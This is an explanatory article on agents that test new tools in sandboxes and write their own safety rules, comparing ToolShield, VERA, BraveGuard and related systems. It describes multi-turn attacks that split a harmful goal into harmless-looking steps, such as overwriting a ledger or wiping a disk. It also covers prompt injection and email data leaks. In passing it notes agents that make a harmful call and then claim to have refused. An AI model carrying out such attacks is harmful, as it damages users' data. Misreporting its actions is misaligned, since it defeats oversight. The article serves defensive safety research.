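# Agents that write their own safety rules by testing tools in a sandbox

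## What it means for an agent to write its own safety rules

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and reading what they return. Asked to tidy a shared folder, an agent moves the files itself, whereas a chatbot only gives advice. Before an agent uses an unfamiliar tool, it can test the tool in an isolated copy of its working environment, where mistakes can't damage anything real, then write rules based on what went wrong and follow them afterwards. *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this, called ToolShield. With ToolShield, the share of harmful multi-message test tasks that agents completed fell by about 30 percentage points on average.

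### Agents, tools and the software around them

An agent repeatedly plans, acts and reads the results, so a small early mistake can lead to a large action later, according to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey by Qi, Li and colleagues. One of its examples is a now-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

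A tool is a set of functions that an agent can call, together with written documentation. Typical tools include file managers, databases and browsers. Agents connect to many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard meant to replace the custom connection that each new data source used to need. Anthropic announced it in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*.

The exchange is simple, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025), part of the specification, sets it out. The software running the agent asks a server, the program that offers the functions, for a list of them. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the function accepts. The model reads the list, picks a function and sends a call, and the server returns a result or an error. If the list changes later, a server that supports change notices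 should send one. (In the protocol's own vocabulary each single function is a "tool". Li and colleagues use the word for the whole set, and that is the more convenient sense when the question is how functions combine.)

Nothing in this exchange guarantees that a description is complete. Developers can label a function "read-only" or "destructive", but these labels are only hints. In a Model Context Protocol blog post (2026), the maintainers concede that many servers ship without labels, and that a server can falsely label a function read-only when it deletes files. Client programs are supposed to assume the worst about an unlabelled function, but they vary in how strictly they do so. The maintainers also point out that labels on individual functions can't capture the risk of combining them. For example, a function that searches email can enable data theft if the same agent also reads untrusted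 web pages and can send messages out.

An agent's harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompt, memory, tools and permissions. Because what the model sees and can do depends on the harness, *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) treats it as something to improve in its own right. A safety rule can be written in the prompt, where the model may or may not follow it, or enforced by a guard, a separate program or model that checks the agent's actions and can block them. A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a folder of dummy files or a database of made-up customers, where actions cannot affect real systems or people.

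### The gap that a new tool opens

Li and colleagues argue that training models to refuse harmful requests deals mainly with obviously harmful text. A tool's harm often comes from what its functions do.

Take an invented example. A company gives its agent a file tool with four functions:

- `read_file` returns a file's contents, or an error if nothing is at that path.
- `write_file` saves text to a path. According to its documentation, it replaces an existing file only when the call explicitly asks for that.
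- `move_file` has a one-line description: it moves a file from a source to a destination.
- `share_link` returns a web address for a file.

The documentation omits one fact. If the destination already holds a file of the same name, `move_file` overwrites it without warning. (The official MCP file server behaves differently: according to Glama's *Move File* listing, its move function fails when the destination exists.)

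A user asks the agent to move March's `report.docx` to the archive, which already contains February's `report.docx`. The agent calls `move_file`, which looks correct but overwrites February's report. Nothing in the request gave the agent a reason to refuse. A model that had read the documentation closely might even overestimate the call's safety, since `write_file` has a safeguard and `move_file` looks less risky.

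An attacker could also use this behaviour. The tool has no delete function, but a disgruntled employee can ask the agent to create a blank file named `ledger.xlsx` in one message and to move it into the finance folder in the next, overwriting the real ledger. This is a multi-turn attack, a harmful request split over several messages that each look harmless. Li and colleagues give a cruder example, in which agents refuse a direct command to wipe a disk but carry it out when it is split into three innocent-looking instructions.

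Retraining the model is a poor answer to this, partly because of cost. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCoEvo*, observe that frequent retraining and redeployment become more expensive as models get larger, and may damage abilities the model already has. Timing is the harder problem, because a user can connect a new MCP server at any time, and a defence that relies on training needs another round for every such tool. A rule added to the prompt takes effect on the next task. A company that rents its model from a developer often cannot retrain it at all.

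### From a test to a rule

First, the agent or a person chooses test cases, which are tasks meant to show whether the tool can cause harm. The agent runs them in the sandbox, and the harness keeps a run record of each attempt (papers usually say "trajectory"), with the instructions, tool calls, results and outcome. From these records the agent writes safety rules, which are reusable instructions about what to refuse, check or do differently. Someone or something then has to check the rules, because a bad one does damage on every later task. The rules that pass this check make up the rule list, which the harness applies during real tasks. The next step is to measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test tasks that the agent completes, and the number of needless refusals, where the agent turns down legitimate work. Finally, the list is updated as tools and tasks change.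 Updating can cause drift, a gradual change that makes the list less safe or less useful without anyone intending it.

For the file tool, a good test case would put two files with the same name in different folders and have the agent move one onto the other. The run record would show that the agent made one call, got a success message, and left a file missing. A sensible rule would be to call `read_file` on the destination before any move and, if a file is there, ask the user.

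ToolShield covers much but not all of this sequence. The agent writes test cases from the documentation, runs them, and distils the record of each run into a safety rule, which Li and colleagues call an "experience". It draws rules from refusals as well as failures, since a refusal shows which dangers the agent already recognises. The agent then adds each new rule to the list, uses it to refine an existing entry, or skips it as already covered. This decision concerns overlap, and no separate stage checks whether a rule is correct. The finished list stays fixed and goes into the agent's context.

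Agents can also explore tools this way for purposes unrelated to safety. *ZhuLong* (2026) describes an agent that writes scripts for chip-design software, where documentation often omits parameter limits, return values and error conditions. The agent reads the available documentation and forms guesses about the gaps, such as whether one parameter accepts an empty list or another allows negative numbers. It then writes a minimal test for each guess, which results in better documentation. Such an agent might well discover that `move_file` overwrites existing files and record this as a neutral fact about the function. To turn that fact into a safety rule, the agent must also judge that somebody could lose a file they wanted.

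### Where the rules come from

ToolShield gets its rules by exploring a tool before use. Other systems of 2026 get theirs elsewhere.

SHE, a system by Qu and colleagues, learns from a fixed set of safety tasks that the agent can attempt repeatedly. A model diagnoses each failure and proposes a small edit to one or more of four parts of the harness: the system prompt, a bank of rules, a memory of failures that earlier edits did not fix, and a policy on tool use. The system then scores the edited harness for safety and usefulness, and keeps the edit only if the scores justify it. The agent's own model never changes. The lessons depend on the tasks in the set, and a new tool may be unlike anything in those tasks.

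Cheng and colleagues object that real work offers no second attempts. Feedback comes only after a task is over, so its lesson can help only with later tasks. Their SafeCoEvo learns under those conditions by revising the harness after every task and, at longer intervals, retraining the guard, a dedicated model that takes fewer resources to retrain than the agent does. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents EVOLVE, which also learns as it goes but writes its rules as code. When it meets an unfamiliar risk, it generates a small checking program, merges it with related programs from a growing library, and has a separate agent audit the result before reuse. Yang and colleagues call these programs "guardrail tools", although they act as guards.

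Only ToolShield strictly fits the method, because its agent tests a particular new tool and has the resulting rules before its first real task. Under SafeCoEvo, an agent might have to overwrite a real report before it learns a rule against doing so. The other systems still provide evidence because they face much the same work once a run has been recorded. They too must turn the log into an instruction, decide whether to trust it, and keep a growing collection of instructions from deteriorating. They go further than ToolShield in checking and updating those instructions, but offer little evidence on whether an agent can pick good tests for a tool it has never seen.

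*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), defines self-evolving agents as those whose own observations, actions, feedback or run records change stored material that shapes their later behaviour. All of these systems fit that definition. The survey's central warning is that legitimate information can become unsafe when reuse gives it wider scope or more authority than it had where it arose. This applies to safety rules too. "Never move a file onto another" is sound advice in an archive, but it gets in the way in a folder where a nightly job replaces yesterday's export with today's.

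### Forbidding the unseen, and forbidding the harms seen

Security researchers were deriving rules from automatic tests a decade before ToolShield. In *Mining Sandboxes*, the abstract of a talk, Zeller (2015) proposed forbidding any behaviour not seen during testing, because it may still occur later. He called this Test Complement Exclusion, where the complement is everything the tests did not reach.

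Jamrozik, von Styp-Rekowsky and Zeller (2016), in a paper also titled *Mining Sandboxes*, turned this into Boxmate, a working program for Android apps. An automatic test generator operates the app while Boxmate records which sensitive resources the app uses. Boxmate then blocks access to any others during normal use. "Sandbox" here means the enforced boundary, whereas for ToolShield it means the place where experiments are run. Extracting a boundary took less than an hour per app, and frequently used features needed few or no confirmations from the user.

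The technique can tighten permissions a good deal. In *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers* (2017), the mined boundaries for eight containers (isolated packages of software) allowed between 66 and 105 system calls (requests a program makes to the operating system), compared with more than 300 under the default boundary. However, a harmless call that the tests missed will later set off a false alarm, although none occurred when the researchers ran the containers' core functions.

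Sandbox mining can also miss malware. *Scaling Up* (Handrick, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025), a later replication, tested how well it detects malware hidden in altered copies of ordinary apps. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of malware caught, was 0.89 on the 102 pairs of apps used in earlier studies but fell to 0.54 on 4,076 pairs. Much of the drop came from one family of adware, in which the method missed 1,170 of 1,337 samples. The method raises an alarm only when the altered app makes a sensitive call that the original did not make in testing, so it misses any abuse that uses only calls the original made.

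Ruan and colleagues later used a language model to simulate the tools in ToolEmu (2023–24). When the agent calls a function, the model writes a plausible result, so nobody has to build a working copy of the tool. Li and colleagues cite ToolEmu as a forerunner, both for emulating tools to identify risks and for generating test cases from documentation. But a model simulating the invented `move_file` tool would have only the one-line description to go on, so it would have to guess whether to report an overwrite or an error. ToolShield instead has the agent execute its test cases in a sandbox and observe the effects.

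ToolShield also reverses the logic of Boxmate. Boxmate's mined sandbox permits all the behaviour that the tests reached and blocks everything else. ToolShield's self-written rule list blocks only the harmful behaviour that the tests reached and permits everything else, including behaviour that was never tested. The mined sandbox lets through harmful behaviour that occurred during testing, because it records only what happened, not whether it was harmful.

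Blocking any action that didn't come up in testing works for an app that does the same few things every day. It works badly for agents, because people use them for tasks that nobody listed in advance. With the file tool, a handful of tests would call all four functions, so a ban on untested functions would block nothing, and February's report would still disappear. A finer ban, on untested files and sequences of calls, would block almost every real request.

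An agent that blocks only the harms it saw in testing stays useful, but it lets through every hazard that no test reached. The wording of a rule may reduce this problem a little, since a language model can extend a rule about `move_file` to a similar function in another tool. But if no test puts a file where another already sits, the rule list will contain nothing about overwriting, and neither the agent nor its owner will have any sign that something is missing. Coverage, the share of a tool's real hazards that the tests reveal, depends first on which tests the agent thinks to write.

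## Choosing what to test, and how many hazards the tests can reach

ToolShield's agent decides what to test using only the new tool's documentation. From this it builds what Li and colleagues call a safety tree, with the tool at the root, a branch for each function and, under each function, the ways it could do damage. The agent first describes in neutral terms what a function makes possible, then works out what would change if it ran only that function. If realistic harm could follow, it lists separate harm scenarios, each with a concrete consequence. Otherwise, it lists no scenarios and does not test the function.

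Each scenario produces two test cases. One puts the whole harmful task into a single message. The other splits it over several messages and can use tools the agent already has, so a test of a file tool might begin with a download in the browser. Across the six models in the study, writing the tests accounted for 4.5% of the cost and running them for 64.7%.

### A tree for the file tool

For the invented file tool with four functions, the tree might look like this:

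| Function | What changes if it runs alone | Harm scenario | One-message test | Multi-turn version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | Nothing | None | None | None |
| `write_file` | A file's contents | Placeholder text replaces the payroll data | Replace everything in `payroll.csv` with the word TEST | Save TEST in a template, then copy the template's text over `payroll.csv` |
| `move_file` | A file's location | A program can't find its settings | Move `settings.json` from the app's folder to the archive | Create a folder called "old", then move the app's settings into it |
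| `share_link` | Perhaps who can open a file | Outsiders can open the salary list | Post a link to `salaries.xlsx` in the public forum | Copy the salaries into `notes.txt`, then post a link to `notes.txt` |

Overwriting, the hazard that destroyed February's report, is missing because the documentation doesn't mention it. A capable model might still think of it, since the standard Unix move command also overwrites by default, but the procedure doesn't ensure that it will.

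`share_link` is a borderline case. Its description says it returns a web address, which makes it sound like a tool that only reads data. Whether the agent tests it depends on whether the agent realises that creating an address may open the file to outsiders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has made that connection, since its rules for a browser tool include one against creating public share links without authorisation.

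Every test in the table is a request for the agent to do something harmful. This matches ToolShield's design, which includes a later prompt for identifying what suggested that the request was harmful. But the person who lost February's report had made a reasonable request. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats such accidents as a separate category. Four of the nine kinds of risk in the benchmark start with an honest user: the agent does subtasks in the wrong order, follows the wording too literally, fills a gap with a false assumption, or wastes resources. For example, an agent could take "clean up my workspace" as permission to delete important files. A test generator that looks only for misuse will find these hazards only by chance.

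The tests may also miss functions that are dangerous only in combination. Li and colleagues write that the agent considers how existing tools could interact with the new one. In their pseudocode, however, the agent makes each multi-turn test by splitting up a one-message test, and each one-message test comes from a function that can do harm alone. The agent may therefore have no scenario from which to build a test of these combinations.

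### Hazards that come from reading

The prompt used to build the tree includes the statement "observing information alone is not harmful". In Li and colleagues' own tree for a file tool, this filter removes `read_file`. They have two sensible aims, which are to avoid wasted effort and to keep the rules from disrupting ordinary work. An agent reads files in nearly every task, and a rule list full of warnings about reading could make it hesitate constantly.

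But reading can lead to harm. Whatever the agent reads enters its context, and a later call can send it somewhere else. The text may also contain instructions that an attacker planted for the agent to follow, which is known as prompt injection. An agent that checks only what each function changes by itself will miss both dangers, because the damage happens in a later call.

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a leak that involves two tools and no attacker. The Brown University group observed it with Claude Haiku 4.5. A user asks the agent to set up a new software project by copying a configuration file from an older one, and later to publish the project on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The configuration file contains a private API key, a password that one program uses to access another company's service. The agent copies the file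 with one tool and publishes the project with Git, which exposes the key. The researchers had made the agent aware of the file's contents.

ToolShield's tree might well lead to a test for this. Publishing code changes something outside the machine, so that function would pass the filter, and an agent might well list "publishes a secret" as a scenario. The resulting test would probably be cruder than the real accident, though, with a user who asks outright for the key to be put online. Copying the configuration file looks harmless in isolation, and often is. In the Brown group's comparison case, the file held only a debugging setting, and the user wanted it published. A useful test would therefore run the same two requests once with a fake key in the file and once without.

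ToolShield's published rules suggest that the filter does leave a gap, though not equally for every tool. None of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 12 rules for the file tool calls for care in opening a file. Its terminal rules do include one against displaying files with names such as `.env` or `secrets.txt`, and another against reading sensitive files and then sending them out. This is probably because a terminal runs any command, so the agent can't dismiss it as a tool that only reads. A hazard that is tested in a tool that combines reading with other powers is therefore missed when reading has its own function. None of the 68 rules that Li and colleagues print for four tools warns about instructions hidden in a file or web page.

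A better filter would also check whether each function can bring in secret or untrusted information and whether it can send information out. Security researchers use the same idea in taint analysis, which traces data through a program from sensitive sources to the points where it could escape. In the file tool, `read_file` is a source and `share_link` is a possible exit, so the filter would select the pair for testing even though `read_file` changes nothing.

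### What a given number of tests can find

The agent can write a test for any hazard it suspects, but it finds an unsuspected hazard only by accident, during a test meant for something else. For instance, the test that moves `settings.json` into the archive would expose the overwriting if the archive happened to hold an older `settings.json`.

Suppose a hazard appears in a fraction p of the tests an agent might write, and the agent draws its tests independently. One test misses the hazard with probability 1 − p, so n tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n.

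Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 193 tests for the five tools in Li and colleagues' study, more than any other model. Seed-1.6, from ByteDance, wrote the fewest, 70. For a hazard that appears in 1% of tests, the chance of missing it is 14% with 193 tests and 49% with 70.

| Number of tests | Missed if p = 5% | Missed if p = 1% | Missed if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 28% | 78% | 98% |
| 70 | 3% | 49% | 93% |
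| 193 | under 0.1% | 14% | 82% |
| 299 | under 0.1% | 5% | 74% |

Getting the risk of a miss down to 5% takes about 3/p tests, or 299 for a hazard that appears in 1% of them.

The same formula gives a tool's expected coverage, which is 1 minus the average of (1 − p)^n over all its hazards, each with its own p. If a tool has ten hazards, five that appear in 5% of tests and five that appear in 0.5%, 70 tests would reveal 63% of the hazards on average, and 193 would reveal 81%. Nearly all the extra coverage comes from the rare hazards, since 70 tests already find almost all the common ones.

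These figures understate the chance that the real test sets miss a hazard, partly because the 193 tests are split across five tools. The browser got 68 and the terminal 51, which leaves 74 for the file system, the database and the note-taking service Notion, or about 25 each. If a hazard belongs to one of those three tools and appears in 1% of its tests, the chance of missing it is about 78%, not 14%.

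The tests also come in pairs. If every scenario produces both a one-message test and a multi-turn version, the 193 tests cover fewer than a hundred separate scenarios. The multi-turn version checks whether the agent still recognises the danger when the request is spread over several messages, but it is less likely to reveal a new fact about the tool. If it never reveals one, the chance of missing a 1% hazard rises from 14% to about 38%.

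One model writes all the tests from one document, so if it overlooks something in one test, it tends to overlook it in the others. For example, a model might have an even chance of following a line of thought that leads to the hazard. If it does, 2% of its tests reveal the hazard, and if it doesn't, none do. The average is still 1%, but the chance that 193 tests all miss the hazard is now 51%. If the filter has removed a hazard, p is zero, so the chance that all n tests miss it, (1 − p)^n, is 1 however large n is.

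In one case study, Li and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write a script that would append AWS credentials (login details for Amazon's cloud service) to a file, then to run it. Using rules that Gemini 3 Flash had generated without any mention of credentials, the agent decided the details were probably sample data and went ahead. Using rules it had generated itself, which covered credentials, it refused at the first message. This is one case, and differences in how the two models turned test runs into rules may have contributed to the different outcomes. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may list more scenarios, but a longer list from one model would still have that model's blind spots.

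### What automatic tests missed in Android apps

The studies that used sandbox mining to detect malware in altered copies of apps provide a rare measurement of what automatic tests miss, because the researchers could tell independently which copies were malicious.

da Costa, Medeiros and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Use of Static and Dynamic Analysis*, re-examined an earlier experiment on 102 pairs of apps. In that experiment, the best of five automatic test generators had identified at most 70% of the malicious copies. All five together identified 77 of the 102, or 75%. If five generators that each missed half the malware had failed independently, together they would have missed about 3%. The actual figure was 25%, so the generators mostly missed the same apps. Adding a second model to write tests for an agent's tool could disappoint in the same way.

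Some of the 75% came from static analysis, which inspects code without running it, rather than from the tests. The program that prepared the apps for the experiment also did this analysis, and da Costa and colleagues found that it alone detected 44% of the malware. Without it, the test generators' results dropped by between 16% and 58%. A separate taint analysis did about as well as the test generators. It makes sense to use both, since reading code and running it can fail for different reasons.

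In the later replication on 4,076 pairs, the method caught only 40% of the malicious apps (1,175 of 2,895). Handrick and colleagues ran each app three times for three minutes, although earlier work had suggested that their test generator reaches nearly everything it ever will within one minute. More testing would not have helped with the two adware families they analyzed by hand. Samples from one family used the same calls as the original app but downloaded a different file. In the other, the changes were probably in a kind of code that the method doesn't monitor. With those two families excluded, the method caught 72% of the malware.

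A test can therefore miss a hazard by never triggering it, or by triggering it without leaving a trace in what the researchers chose to record. Extra tests help only with the first problem. An agent that counts only changes as harm also has the second problem, because it can read a secret during a test and not count that as harm.

### Deciding when to stop

Nobody knows p for a hazard that hasn't appeared yet, but we can estimate how much remains hidden from the hazards found so far. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of hazards that appeared in exactly one test, divided by the number of tests.

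The coverage formula implies that the number of new hazards to expect from the nth test equals the expected number of hazards that appear exactly once in n tests, divided by n. If each test shows a given hazard with probability p, that hazard appears exactly once in n tests with probability n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1), because any of the n tests could be the one that shows it while the others miss. Summing over all hazards and dividing by n gives the sum of p × (1 − p)^(n − 1). Each term is the probability that the first n − 1 tests miss a hazard and the nth shows it, so the sum is the expected number of new hazards from the nth test.

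Suppose 70 tests of the file tool turned up twelve hazards, seven of them only once. The estimated chance that the next test will reveal a new hazard is 7/70, or 10%, so stopping would be premature. If only two hazards had appeared exactly once after 193 tests, the estimate would be about 1%. Another test would then not be worth the effort, unless the remaining hazards could be very serious.

*STADS* (2018), a paper that treats software testing as a search for new species, brought this estimate from ecology into testing. Two hundred tests is a small sample for such an estimate. Its mean squared error is below 1/n for n tests, so the typical error could be as high as 7 percentage points with 193 tests and 12 with 70. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a stricter guarantee for a different purpose. At 95% confidence, that guarantee only places the estimate from 193 tests within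 37 points of the true value, and getting within 5 points would take about 10,000 tests. A high estimate is a good reason to keep testing, but a low estimate from a small set of tests is weak evidence that the search is complete.

The estimate also depends on how the harness counts tests. If each scenario has two versions and both reveal the same hazard, the two should count as one test. Otherwise almost no hazard will appear exactly once, and the estimate will fall towards zero far too early. ToolShield would also need to tally how many tests led to each rule, because it skips lessons that its rule list already covers, so the finished list doesn't show repeats. Even with correct counts, the estimate covers only hazards that the agent's way of writing tests could reach, so it leaves out any in functions that the filter removed.

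The estimate is useful even when no test has revealed any harm. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that in that case it gives an upper limit on the chance that the next test exposes an error. To get this limit, the harness has to count distinct behaviours of any kind, such as each new type of result or side effect. An unseen harmful behaviour would also be a new behaviour, so its probability can't exceed the total probability of all new behaviours.

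### Combinations outnumber any budget

Testing functions in combination quickly becomes expensive. An agent with 40 functions has 40 × 39 = 1,560 ordered pairs of different functions and 40 × 39 × 38 = 59,280 ordered triples. Order matters because reading a secret and then opening a public page differs from doing the reverse. If each test cost 50 cents, testing every pair once would cost $780 and testing every triple once would cost nearly $30,000, for one model and one choice of inputs. Even if each test covered a different pair, 193 tests would reach 12% of the pairs.

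*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) presents SafeAudit, a system that systematically lists chains of tool calls and then generates user requests that would lead an agent through each chain. ToolShield works in the opposite order, starting with a harm and looking for a way to cause it. Starting from chains can expose harms that nobody would have thought to list, because SafeAudit includes strange combinations whether or not anyone suspects them. But it also produces many chains that make no sense or can't hurt anyone.

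Sorting functions into sources and exits reduces the number of pairs to test. If 10 of the 40 functions can bring in secret or untrusted information and 5 can send information out, there are at most 50 pairs to test for leaks. This would miss some dangerous combinations, such as the `move_file` trick with the blank ledger, which destroys data without leaking any. But it would find the Git leak with a manageable number of tests, provided the agent counted copying a file as reading it.

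### Tests from outside the agent

The simplest way to add to the tests an agent thinks of itself is to use a fixed list of risks. Yergattikar's *Securing the Tool Layer* derives one from more than 80 attack techniques that the SAFE-MCP initiative has catalogued for tools using the Model Context Protocol. LPS-Bench lists nine kinds of planning risk, which several models and human reviewers helped turn into 570 test cases. The underlying situations came from security experts, older benchmarks and suggestions by language models.

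A fixed list takes almost no work to reuse, and it lets an owner compare two tools or two versions of an agent on the same terms. It also doesn't depend on the agent's suspicions. If prompt injection is on the list, `read_file` gets tested for it whether or not the agent considers reading files risky. But a list can't include attacks that appeared after it was written, and a general list covers few of the hazards specific to one company's file tool.

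Automated risk discovery is meant to keep the list growing. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents VERA, whose agent searches research papers and sorts what it finds into risks, attack methods and working environments. About 800 papers yielded 124 risks, 77 attack methods and 30 environments. The agent can add, extend, merge or delete entries as it reads, so two names for the same attack don't become two categories.

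Those lists allow 286,440 combinations, of which VERA tests only a sample. For each pair of a risk and a method, it samples ten environments and discards any that lack the resources the attack needs. After removing duplicates, it had 39,078 candidate goals, of which 1,600 became working test cases. Each case has an attack goal, a starting state such as a mailbox containing a password, and a program that checks whether the harm occurred. Each also has a harmless version and a version in which the test system can alter the results that tools return. The latter covers what ToolShield's filter leaves out, because an altered result can carry hostile instructions to an agent that is only reading.

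VERA's breadth makes it more attractive to a company that tests many agents than to someone who has just connected one unfamiliar tool. Its entries describe harms in general terms, and a new category needs support from at least five separate papers or attack scenarios. This requirement filters out noise but also delays the addition of newly described attacks.

*BraveGuard* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on new threats. Its system searches security reports and analyses of agent systems as well as research papers. It records each threat as a harm, a method of attack and a reason the agent might fail to stop it. A model then writes tasks in which every step looks plausible but the whole sequence does damage. For example, data theft might look like routine debugging. An agent runs the tasks, and the labelled records of those runs are used to train a guard.

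BraveGuard then uses the guard's mistakes to choose the next tests. It sets aside some of its run records, checks which ones the guard misjudges, and looks for patterns in those mistakes by type of risk, attack, tool and length. If the guard keeps missing attacks hidden in files, BraveGuard searches for more of these attacks in the next round and writes more tasks that include them. The search for threats ends when it has found a target number of documents or new entries, or when its search terms stop leading to anything new. ToolShield could use similar feedback by running a second round of tests on the hazards its first rules failed to prevent.

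Guards trained this way averaged 82% accuracy on run records from an agent based on GPT-5.5, compared with 39% for guards already available. The gap overstates the value of fresh threat reports, because several of the older guards were poor at judging whole run records. The two best older guards reached about 65%, and GPT-5.4 reached 74% when simply asked to judge. Training on complete runs may account for much of the gain, whatever the source of the tasks.

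The tool's code is another source, when it is available. It can show effects that the documentation omits, and Adam and colleagues give the example of a file-writing function that also sends usage statistics over the network. Their analyser lists each kind of effect the code could have, such as writing to disk or contacting a server. An agent could compare that list with the documentation and write a test for every discrepancy. However, many tools run on somebody else's server, where the user can't inspect the code, and code is harder to analyse in flexible languages such as Python, which developers use for many tools. The lists are also coarse. For `move_file`, the analyser would report that the function writes to the file system, which the agent already knew.

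So a tester could use all of these sources and still miss the overwritten report. Lists of threats cover attacks, but overwriting a file with another of the same name is an ordinary software fault. People who test conventional software routinely check for such faults by trying a file that already exists, an empty input, a missing folder, and a name with odd characters. Testing those four conditions on each of the file tool's three functions that might change something would add twelve tests, one of which would put a second `report.docx` in the archive.

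## Running the tests, and where a sandbox differs from real use

A test that puts a second `report.docx` in the archive will expose the overwriting only if `move_file` behaves in the sandbox as it does in real use. A person or program also has to compare the archive before and after the move, because `move_file` returns success even when it overwrites a file.

### Three ways to build a sandbox

A tester can run the real tool on disposable data, write a mock version by hand, or have a language model imitate the tool.

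| Sandbox | Cost | Fidelity | Typical error in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool, disposable data | High: someone must set up each service and reset it after every run | The tool's real behaviour in artificial surroundings | A rule depends on something only the sandbox has |
| Hand-written mock | Programming work for each tool, then very little per run | Whatever its author knew and thought to include | The author's assumptions come back as findings |
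| Language model as the tool | Little set-up, but a model call for every tool call | Plausible, and possibly different each time | A rule guards against invented behaviour, or ignores real behaviour |

VERA, the test system by Feng and colleagues, gives each run its own 12 containers. They hold the agent, a gateway that relays its tool calls, and real, working services for email, code hosting, payments, messaging and web search. The services offer 72 functions in total. Every run starts from a fresh copy of this setup, and parallel runs have separate networks and data.

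In Li and colleagues' study of ToolShield, running 706 tests across six models cost $219, or about 31 cents per test. The cost depends heavily on the tool. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the whole procedure, from writing tests to writing rules, cost 37 cents per test for the file tool and $2.07 for Notion. These figures appear to cover only model fees, not the work of building the environments.

Even a real tool can behave differently on another machine. Linux normally treats `Report.docx` and `report.docx` as two files, while Windows treats them as one. An agent testing the file tool in a Linux container could safely move one into a folder that holds the other, but the same move on a Windows office PC could overwrite the file already there.

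Mock tools avoid the set-up. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark with 53 of them, including a web search and a terminal, none of which executes anything. The researchers prepared suitable outputs for each task in advance, and the software picks one by matching it to the agent's query. It also keeps earlier results so that later calls can build on them. Runs are safe and repeatable, but an unforeseen call may get an output written for a different call.

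Mocks can also behave in ways that nobody chose. A Python mock of the file tool would probably store the files in a dictionary that pairs each path with its contents. Assigning new contents to an existing path replaces the old ones, so this mock overwrites files whether or not the real tool does. If the real tool refuses to overwrite, as the official MCP file server does, the agent will learn to guard against an accident that can't happen with the real tool.

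Imitation by a language model is the quickest option to set up. In one prompt from EVOLVE, the system by Yang and colleagues that writes its rules as code, a model reads the user's request, the agent's action and a description of a guard program, then predicts whether the program would return true or false. The program doesn't run in that step, so an ordinary bug could go unnoticed. ToolEmu imitated the agents' tools in a similar way. Other systems imitate the agent's possible next steps as it makes a decision. One is the Speculative Safety Honeypot, which *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) compares with ToolShield. A model imitating `move_file` might report an error in one run and a success in the next, and the rule list would depend on which result came up.

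Testers can establish what a function does only by running the real tool. A mock tool is enough to test how an agent responds to a situation the tester already understands, such as a web page containing hostile instructions. Mocks work best as a low-effort way to pick scenarios for a real run.

### What a run record must hold

In the invented file tool, the record of the fatal move would look like this:

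| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Starting state | `inbox/report.docx` has March's text and `archive/report.docx` has February's |
| Call | `move_file` from `inbox/report.docx` to `archive/report.docx` |
| Result | Success |
| Final state | `inbox` is empty and `archive/report.docx` has March's text |

The call and its result look exactly like those of a harmless move. A listing of the archive also looks right, since it shows one file called `report.docx` both before and after. The harness can detect the loss only by comparing contents, for example by computing a fingerprint of every file before and after the run and looking for any that have vanished. Here the fingerprint of February's report has vanished, although nobody asked for a deletion.

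VERA keeps all four parts. It saves the starting state as a script and replays it before each run. The gateway records each call with both the result the service returned and the result the agent received, because VERA sometimes alters a result to simulate an attack. A checking program then inspects the final state while the services are still running, so it can query them directly.

Feng and colleagues rank this evidence by how hard it is to falsify. The final state comes first, then the tool calls, then the agent's words. An agent may make the harmful call and then claim it refused, or report success when nothing changed. A tool call isn't conclusive either, since it may have had no effect. The agent's words count only when the words themselves are harmful, such as when it includes a password in its reply.

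VERA could still miss damage to February's report. Each checking program checks only for the harm its test was meant to cause, and it runs only if the testing agent judges that the attack succeeded. This prevents false alarms but misses unplanned damage. A general comparison of the state before and after would catch that damage, but it would also turn up many harmless changes to sort through.

ToolShield's records contain less information. Li and colleagues describe them as containing the full sequence of tool calls and whether the agent refused, attempted or completed the task. Without a snapshot of the files, the agent would probably learn about the overwriting only if it looked in the archive both before and after the move.

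The record should also state why a run ended. Ma and colleagues found that some agents seemed safer on harder tasks because they couldn't manage the work, and the scoring counted the breakdown as a refusal. Breakdowns are common. In VERA's harmless versions, where the agent only had to do a legitimate job, an average of 70.5% of runs succeeded. ToolShield also draws rules from refusals, so a breakdown recorded as a refusal would give it a false basis for a rule.

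### What running adds to reading the documentation

Li and colleagues tried to measure the value of running the tests. They compared the full ToolShield with a cheaper condition on 100 multi-turn attacks, with these attack success rates:

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88% | 81% |
| Cheaper condition | 42% | 69% |
| Full ToolShield | 15% | 57% |

The paper gives two conflicting descriptions of the condition without sandbox testing. According to the main text, the agent wrote rules directly from the documentation, without running anything. According to the appendix, it received generic safety instructions and no learned rules. The conflict remains in the revised version, where one table lists this condition's figures, 42% and 69%, under "Baseline", the name for the generic instructions. Two separate conditions are unlikely to produce the same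 figures for both models, so one description is probably wrong.

If the main text is right, reading the documentation removed 46 points for Claude and 12 for Gemini, and running the tests removed another 27 for Claude and 12 for Gemini. Treating the conditions as independent samples of 100 tasks each, the margin of error on the gains from testing is roughly 12 points for Claude and 13 for Gemini. Claude's gain would therefore be solid, but Gemini's could be chance. If the appendix is right, the experiment shows only that learned rules beat generic advice and doesn't measure the value of running the tests.

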